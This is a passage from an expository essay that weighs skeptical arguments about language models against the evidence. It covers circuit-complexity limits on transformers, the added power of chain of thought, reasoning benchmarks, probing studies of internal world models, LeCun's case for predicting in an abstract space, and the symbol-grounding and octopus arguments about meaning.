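A circuit in this sense is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through from input to output. In the circuits that define the class of problems called TC⁰, each gate computes NOT of one input, or AND, OR or majority vote of any number of inputs. The depth must stay the same however long the input is, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). Such a circuit can do a great deal of work in parallel, but only a fixed number of successive steps, each using the result of the one before.

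Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This assumption is generous, since real models use a fixed number of bits. The result is consistent with the transformer's design, which has a fixed number of layers that each process all the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, and parallelism makes it practical to train models on so much text.

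According to the theorem, no training or setting of the weights will let one pass exactly solve a problem outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations and general planning among the problems it rules out. This list depends on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If it isn't, a single pass might be able to solve linear equations.

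Even if they are right, the theorem is limited in three ways. It applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a large model may solve every instance that anyone cares about. It concerns exact solutions, so a model might still be right nearly always. Merrill and Sabharwal also state that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, as every chat assistant does.

### What a chain of thought adds

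The next year, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied the case they had left out, in which a transformer may write tokens before answering. They asked how its power depends on the number of those tokens.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and asks where each one ended up. A person can keep track by writing down the order of the cups after each move. A transformer can do the same by generating a token that records each new order. It can compute each token in one pass, because the new order depends only on the last order and the next move. This procedure is a finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one item at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate any such machine on an input of length n by generating about n tokens.

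They extend the idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a long tape. The transformer stores changes rather than the whole tape. Each token records one change: the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the latest change there.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
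|---|---|
| None | Only those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Hardly more than with none |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |

The last row means that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can, in principle, solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A chain of polynomial length cannot solve anything outside P, but neither can a conventional program that runs in polynomial time.

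This theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Their construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered way of normalizing vectors, though Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be arbitrarily long. Writing out every step can also take too many tokens. Solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns by the usual method takes several hundred thousand multiplications and additions, so a model that wrote out each one would need at least that many tokens. A model that can run a program would solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

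In the four-premise schema, the first two premises are that a transformer has a fixed number of layers (1) and that a single pass therefore cannot carry out a number of dependent steps that grows with the problem (2). The other two are that some reasoning requires such a growing number of steps (3) and that nothing could supply the missing steps while the system remains an autoregressive language model (4). The two theorems together support the first three premises, given the usual assumptions, and refute the fourth. The same two researchers proved both theorems within about a year.

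To do well at some tasks, a model must use the content of its chain of thought, so a skeptic cannot dismiss the chain as always being only for show. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the chain is replaced with anything that ignores its content, such as filler tokens, the model's accuracy falls to whatever a fixed number of passes can achieve. For a task much like following the cups, that is no better than guessing once the input is long enough.

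Their experiments support this. They gave small transformers a list of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the combined result, which is one of 60 possibilities. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were always right, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased this chain of results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. They also erased the chains of publicly available reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. That drop is harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, and because a finished chain often states the answer, which the model then only has to copy.

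Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that people understand complicated sentences better with more time, or with pencil and paper, and held that these aids change the resources available to a person, not what the person knows. If that is a fair way to judge people, a model that fails without a chain of thought and succeeds with one should be judged the same way.

### Multiplication, kiwis and disks

Between 2023 and 2025, three groups measured how well models reason after training, which can't be inferred from theorems about what weights could do. Skeptics came to cite all three results routinely.

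Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" type and an optimization problem. They represented each problem as a graph showing how its intermediate results depend on one another. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was almost perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. They argued that models match pieces of a calculation to similar pieces in their training data instead of learning the general procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal cite the paper's finding that GPT-4 did worse as the graph got deeper, as one would expect of a system that can take few dependent steps.

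This was good evidence about those models, but it stopped being good evidence about transformers in general when Bai and colleagues trained a tiny one to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for a different weakness. They turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A system that had learned the method should do equally well on every version. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest models' scores hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

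The researchers then added a sentence that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points for the weakest models, by 32 for GPT-4o and by 17.5 for o1-preview.

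The kiwi result is the most informative of the three, because the arithmetic is trivial and the models failed to recognize which information was relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models copy the reasoning steps they saw in training, where nearly every number in a word problem has a use. But they did not give people the same questions, and some people would also use the extra number, since school problems teach them to expect every number to matter. The reasoning model also lost far less accuracy than the others, which suggests that training can reduce this weakness.

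*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step, including the Towers of Hanoi and a river crossing in which a boat must carry pairs of people across without leaving anyone in unsafe company. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi did not help.

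*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus and later described as partly a joke, raised two objections within days. The first was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross safely in a boat for three, yet the Apple group had counted every attempt at these as a failure. The second was that the models had to write out every move in the Towers of Hanoi, and the largest puzzles needed more text than they could produce. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

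The objection about the river crossing is decisive, but the one about output limits is only partly right. A puzzle with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so at about ten tokens per move, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000. The models could use about 64,000, which explains failures from 13 disks up, or from somewhat fewer if a model works through the moves before giving its answer. But the models were already failing at 10 disks or fewer. Writing the program is also an easier test than it seems, because many textbooks contain the solution.

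Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, reasoning models handled puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Towers of Hanoi, the models still began to fail at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages so that output limits mattered less. The river-crossing failure was therefore an error in the test, but the Hanoi failure showed a real difficulty in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, at least for models of mid-2025. Meyerson and colleagues' voting system later solved the Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, so a system built from language models can overcome this difficulty.

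### The mathematics of 2026

If language models could only reassemble reasoning from their training data, research mathematics should be one of the last things they manage. The research organisation Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath benchmark with this in mind. The hardest level, Tier 4, consists of 50 unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be as hard as research, each with an answer that a program can check. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems.

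In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. Errors may have lowered the earlier score, but not by nearly enough to explain the change. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a model that solved 5% of the total would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. A correct answer also doesn't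 prove correct reasoning, since a model can sometimes guess the answer from a pattern without being able to prove it.

Proofs are better evidence in this respect. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and Lean does not check whether a result is new or interesting. The other manuscripts have no machine-checked proof, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to read the 722 manuscripts, so their number should be treated as weak evidence for now.

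But a single long, correct and original proof would refute the claim that these systems cannot carry out many dependent steps on a new problem. The machine-checked manuscripts very probably include such proofs. OpenAI does not publish full details of how its models work or what software surrounds them, so the results are stronger evidence of what its systems can do than of which mechanism is responsible.

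The kiwi example was also meant to show that success on hard problems does not guarantee robustness on easy ones. The closest test of a 2026 model is the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, in which scrambling names affected Gemini 3.1 Pro much less than it affected older models. But a model could be nearly unaffected by renaming and still be misled by an irrelevant sentence. Contracts and medical notes are full of irrelevant details, so anyone who relies on a model to read them has reason to test this directly.

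### Success that may still not be reasoning

Some skeptics accept the results but deny that they amount to reasoning. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue this about abduction, which means inferring a likely explanation from an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. They grant that language models produce plausible explanations and score close to people on tests that ask for the best one. But they hold that the models produce this text from learned associations without reasoning, and that it looks like reasoning because the people who wrote the training data reasoned.

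Their view of the chain of thought is similar. They write that asking a model to think step by step triggers a style of output that imitates how people set out their reasoning, and that this style goes along with correct answers in the training data. The experiments by He and colleagues make this hard to accept as a full explanation. If only the style mattered, a chain with the right look and the wrong content should do nearly as well, but on the rearrangement task the model needs the actual intermediate results. However, Højer cites a finding that nonsensical chains of thought can still improve performance on certain tasks. Both findings can be true, since a chain may store information in a form that people cannot read, and some tasks may not need a chain at all.

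Floridi and colleagues argue, in part, that language models propose explanations but cannot tell whether they are true or check them against reality. A model that proposes a proof, reads the error messages from the proof checker Lean and repairs the faulty step does check its work, at least in mathematics. Floridi and colleagues anticipate this kind of example and reply that a model that needs another system to check its answers "only proves the point". That reply is reasonable for the model alone, but it does not apply to the model and checker combined. People also rely on instruments, colleagues and written calculations to find out whether their explanations are right.

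The rest is a constitutive claim, like Højer's. No proof a model produces, however long or original, could refute it, because the objection is to how the model produced the proof. Such a claim needs evidence about what happens inside the model, but Floridi and colleagues mostly infer it from the training objective and token sampling.

They recommend that people examine a model's explanations critically. This advice is equally sensible whether the model reasons and makes mistakes or only seems to reason. OpenAI's warning about its unchecked manuscripts amounts to the same advice.

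## The argument that they have no model of the world

Many skeptics trace language models' failures in planning and reasoning to a single cause, the lack of a world model. On this view, a language model has learned how people write about blocks and kiwis but contains nothing that represents blocks or kiwis. The claim is hard to assess because "world model" has at least three meanings. A car's navigation device has a world model in all three senses.

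- *An internal state.* The device stores its current position. In a neural network, researchers look for a pattern of activity from which they can decode how things currently stand.
- *A set of laws.* The device holds a map of which street leads where, and the same map applies to every trip. In physics, the laws would be a few equations that apply to every case.
- *A simulator for choosing actions.* The device tries out possible routes on the map and picks one before the car moves.

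A system can have some of these without the others. A phone that displays its coordinates has a state but no map. A paper map contains the laws of the street network but doesn't show where its user is. A weather program has a state and laws and simulates the atmosphere, but never uses the result to choose an action. A chess program that picked moves by looking up what followed in a huge archive of games would have a crude simulator without any laws.

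### What a child sees

LeCun, who also made the argument about accumulating errors, makes the best-known case that language models lack a world model, by which he mainly means a simulator. His premises are roughly these.

1. A language model learns by predicting tokens, mostly in text.
2. It has no model of the physical world.
3. Planning and human-level intelligence require one.
4. More text and larger models will not supply it.

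LeCun supports the fourth premise by comparing amounts of data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. He put the text used to train a language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take 170,000 years to read, so the child had received 50 times as much data. In a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, The Decoder reports, LeCun instead put the text at about 30 trillion words, or half a million years of reading, and the child's data at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same as for the largest language models.

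The figures for the child don't agree. At 20 megabytes per second, a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, so the later total seems to assume a tenth of that rate. Depending on which figures are used, the child has received either far more data than a language model or about the same amount.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees is nearly the same from one moment to the next, while people mostly write down what they think is worth saying. LeCun could reply that repetition helps a learner find what stays constant, and that children also push and drop things to see what happens, which a system that only reads text cannot do. The point about acting on the world seems stronger than the byte comparison. He notes that children learn about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while no robot can yet clear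 a dinner table.

### Predicting without the details

LeCun's other argument is about what a system should predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. There are about 10^24,000 possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, too many for any system to list a probability for each. LeCun says that attempts to learn about the world by predicting video pixel by pixel have failed for 20 years.

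He proposes to predict in an abstract space instead, with a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). An encoder E turns what the system sees now, x, into a vector, and turns what it sees next, y, into another. A predictor P tries to get from the first vector to the second, given the action a. In a simple version, training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf on a roadside tree. Training has to prevent the encoder from turning everything into the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To act, the system would run the predictor on several courses of action and choose the one that best met its goals, within built-in limits.

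In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta after twelve years to pursue this research, which he calls Advanced Machine Intelligence, at a new company. According to The Decoder, Meta remains a partner but does not control the content of the work. In a New York Times interview in January 2026, summarized by NYU (2026), he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end".

Language models do not predict pixels, so the argument about pixels, though it may well be right, counts against them only if text contains too little information about the world. LeCun once gave a test of whether it does.

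### Pushing the table

In an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, and said that a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it were as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

GPT-4, which came out 14 months later, answered the question correctly. Later models also tend to add that the object may slide or topple if the push is sudden. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview, since most of its training data ended in September 2021. But OpenAI trained it on images as well as text, so it was not a pure test of what a model can learn from text alone.

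One correct answer refutes a claim of "never", but it is weak evidence of general physical understanding. The prediction probably failed for the same reason as Bar-Hillel's prediction about the box and the pen, since many stories about spilled drinks and moved furniture make sense only if objects move with tables.

### A board that the model never saw

A small world makes it easier to study whether a text predictor can form an internal state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose the board game Othello, in which each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "C4", without being given the board or the rules.

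On new games, the model's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because the model did almost as well after the researchers removed from its training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on a test that included such games was 0.02%.

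They then trained a probe, a second, much smaller network, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. In the best layer, its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. A simpler linear probe failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white.

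To check whether the model uses this information about the board, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe read one square differently, then tested whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

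*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar probing results from seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy. So a system trained only to predict the next token can build an internal state and use it, which refutes the second premise in its broadest form. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and a model can track the board without accurately representing how the game works.

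### Good routes, bad map

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a program has a model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

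"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests whether a program has a coherent model of the world. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a program with such a model should allow the same continuations after both. The paper applies this test to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which it represents as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "SW". Some models learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, and others from random wandering.

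Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But this model often allowed different continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. It scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether the continuations matched, and the model trained on random routes scored 0.50.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the second model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips did not seem to explain the impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

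Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random routes and found a good map. They could read the current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also correctly predicted which intersection a legal move led to in 89% of cases. In 200 test scenes, they edited the model's internal position to an intersection one move from the destination, and the model chose the right move from there 93% of the time. Edits towards random intersections worked 8% of the time.

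The model failed mostly because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a limited space. On long trips far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for a different one can take over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at another intersection. This probably explains why random errors did not produce as bad a map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

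This rescues only one of the models. The table compares it with the model that was so good at finding short routes.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 74% |
| Same continuations from the same place (score out of 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
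| Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The first column is good evidence for the skeptics. The model there gives excellent directions despite having a poor map, and it fails when a few detours push it off its usual routes. But both models are transformers trained to predict the next token, so neither the architecture nor the objective caused the difference. The most likely cause is the training data, since random wandering covers far more of the ways to reach each intersection. Human writing may be more like the shortest routes, because people seldom describe pointless actions, though nobody has shown that this matters for large models.

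Another comparison by Beckmann and colleagues gives LeCun some support. One transformer also learned to predict its own next internal state, which resembles his idea of prediction in an abstract space. It represented streets better than a similar transformer trained only on tokens (95% against 82%), but was only slightly better at handling detours. The improvement also came from adding an objective to an ordinary transformer, without replacing it.

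### Kepler without Newton

The map of Manhattan is a long list of facts, whereas the laws of physics are compact. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling apples and tides:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler's laws to Newton's law of gravitation.

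Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to do this, but its predictions were badly wrong. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces, they got a different absurd law from each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

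They ran a small version of the test on three large reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out themselves. Anyone who did could have multiplied each of the ten numbers by the squared distance from the sun, found that the result was always the same, and used it to calculate the rest. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the poor answers came from failing to apply a law they knew.

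A more mundane explanation for the small transformer's failure is the way its coordinates were encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from data that position 3,500 is next to position 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

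Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make it tolerate its own errors. When the model was given the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the forces less well. When it was given only the last two, the reverse was true. It had learned a Newtonian method, apparently because two points are too few to fit a curve. Unlike Li and colleagues with Othello, they did not edit these internal values to check that the model uses them, so the evidence is weaker.

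The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because fitting to many points averages out the noise. Learning ellipses is a good solution for a transformer whose task is to continue an orbit, and ellipses are also a compact and consistent set of laws. Newton's law becomes necessary when the task changes, for example to predicting a force or an orbit around two suns.

### Physics on paper and in pictures

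The models in these studies are tiny by current standards, and each learned only one subject. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also tested general-purpose models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 out of 1. So at least one general-purpose model, from 2023, had the same gap as the taxi models.

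Tests from 2026 give different results depending on whether the problem is presented as text. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked six leading physics benchmarks and concluded that the best models now solve well-defined textbook-style problems almost perfectly, which flawed questions and grading had hidden. On one benchmark, the corrections raised the score from 61% to 87%.

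Research is harder. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) set AI agents 56 tasks that each required a whole piece of physics research, and the best agent, based on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, succeeded in 46 of 168 attempts. Experts who read the records blamed mainly a lack of rigour, such as agents checking a result against itself, followed by a lack of expert intuition. Missing knowledge of physics was a smaller problem. The lack of intuition might interest LeCun, but it concerns what a good physicist would try next rather than the everyday physical knowledge a toddler has.

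Pictures and video give him better evidence. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), models answered questions about images of simple mechanical set-ups. GPT-5 got 70% of the balance questions and 70% of the lever questions right, a mediocre result for a model that can solve university problems about both. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) tested spatial reasoning about video as it plays. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59, people scored 92, and random guessing scored 31. For 32 of the 38 systems, the hardest questions were the ones that required a map of the scene independent of the camera's viewpoint.

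*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) found much the same on a different set of spatial tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored 61 and people scored 88. The largest gap, 51 points, was in working out how a scene looks from another position. Letting models answer by drawing did not help, and the best image generator scored 54.

These gaps are large, on tasks that people find easy, and they appear where LeCun's argument implies they would. But they don't show that his explanation is right. A model might reason well about space but receive a poor description from the component that turns images into vectors. These systems learned from pictures as well as text, so a shortage of visual data cannot be the whole explanation. Both spatial tests appeared before GPT-6 Astra, and scores on other benchmarks have risen so fast that these gaps may not last.

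### Absent, or unnecessary?

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "world model" means. If it means an internal state, the premise is false, because researchers have found and edited such states in several models. If it means laws, the premise is true of some models and false of others with the same architecture, depending on their training data and how it was presented. Large models can state the laws of physics and use them in textbook problems, but they may still fail to apply those laws unprompted.

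The evidence is weakest for a world model that can simulate the results of possible actions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model follows an internal compass that points towards the destination, together with a record of which turns are legal, and does not try out routes. Reasoning models can do more by writing down the situation after each possible action, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done something like this when it solved Sokoban puzzles. But those puzzles have exact rules, and nobody has shown that a language model can reliably simulate a kitchen, which has no such rules.

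The third premise is too strong. A model can find the shortest route on almost every trip with a bad map, and can predict orbits without having learned the forces involved. Defenders of the premise usually reply that such success is fragile, and the detour tests support them, since the model with the better map did far better. A coherent world model therefore matters most when conditions change, which they often do. Even then it is not enough, because a model with a good map can still lose track of its position.

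People also manage without a coherent understanding of physics. In 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked university students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curved path, although the ball would go straight. Students who believe this can still catch a ball and clear a table. A robot that clears tables probably doesn't need Newton's laws either, but it does need to predict what will happen to a stack of plates when it pulls one out. LeCun may be right that text is a poor way to learn this, but his argument doesn't rule out a transformer learning it from other data.

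## The argument that text alone cannot supply meaning

LeCun doubts that a machine can learn from text how tables and plates behave. According to an older argument, it could not even learn what "table" and "plate" mean. Some versions of this argument imply that the machine will fail at certain tasks, while others would hold however well it performed. The best-known version aimed at language models combines both kinds of claim.

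### The room and the dictionary

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to send back fluent answers without understanding either. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their shapes (syntax) is not enough for meaning (semantics).

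Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so the quality of a chatbot's answers is not evidence for or against his argument. Critics often reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though the person in it doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. The two sides disagree about what understanding is, and nobody has proposed a test that both would accept.

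The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem a more practical form in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad asked how symbols in a machine could have meaning of their own, without a person to interpret them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was attacking neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad was concerned only with symbolic programs and thought the problem could be solved.

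*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution. A system would form sensory images of objects, then reduce them to the features that distinguish categories. These categories would give meaning to a basic set of symbols, and the system could build the rest by combining them, as one might explain "zebra" to someone who has seen horses and stripes. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), more than thirty years after proposing this solution, Harnad still holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct connection to objects through the senses and movement.

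### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied these ideas to language models. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it finds statistical patterns in the messages and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

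Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. For example, "Open the window!" conveys the speaker's wish that the listener open a certain window. On their account, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Their argument fits the four-premise schema as follows.

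1. A language model learns only by predicting strings of text.
2. Text alone does not contain enough information to recover what its writers intended or what their words refer to.
3. Meaning is a link between words and something outside language, so learning meaning requires that information.
4. More text or a different kind of language model will not supply it.

They conclude that a language model "cannot in principle" learn meaning. This is a claim about what meaning is, and much of it depends on the definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) interprets them as saying that systems that handle only form do not understand meaning *by definition*.

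But Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, also make a claim about capability. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Bar-Hillel similarly argued that a machine could not hold the endless facts it needed for translation. Both arguments overlook systems that generalize from a limited number of cases.

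Bender and Koller also cite research showing that children need contact with other people to learn a language. Dutch children who watched German television, for example, did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but language models have learned to write fluent German from text, so little follows from it about what a machine needs to use a language well.

### Sticks, sums and catapults

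To see how a real model would do in the octopus's place, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the scenario of the bear and the sticks. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a scene in which a survivalist gives advice, and printed the model's first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another it was to strap the sticks to one's chest.

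Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five). They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

That prediction was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was a pure language model in their sense. In OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers without error when its prompt included a few examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites later work in which even small transformers learned to add.

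The catapult example fared little better. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers when asked how to build a catapult. Nobody seems to have published a careful rerun of the bear prompt, which is also harder to score than a sum. A model trained on the web has an advantage over the octopus because it has processed instructions for catapults and descriptions of coconuts, not just the conversation of two castaways. The amount of text affects performance, though Bender and Koller may be right that it is irrelevant to meaning as they define it.

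A defender can reply that these tests were not central to the argument. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes researchers for citing Bender and Koller as if they had found a fault in particular models, when their thesis is about what is possible in principle. This is a fair reading of the thesis, but the claim about "any pure LM" is still a prediction.

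Bender and Koller themselves discussed a possible counterexample to their thesis. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to learn from. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that their argument would then imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. This would save the thesis, but each defence of this kind reduces the number of tasks for which meaning matters.

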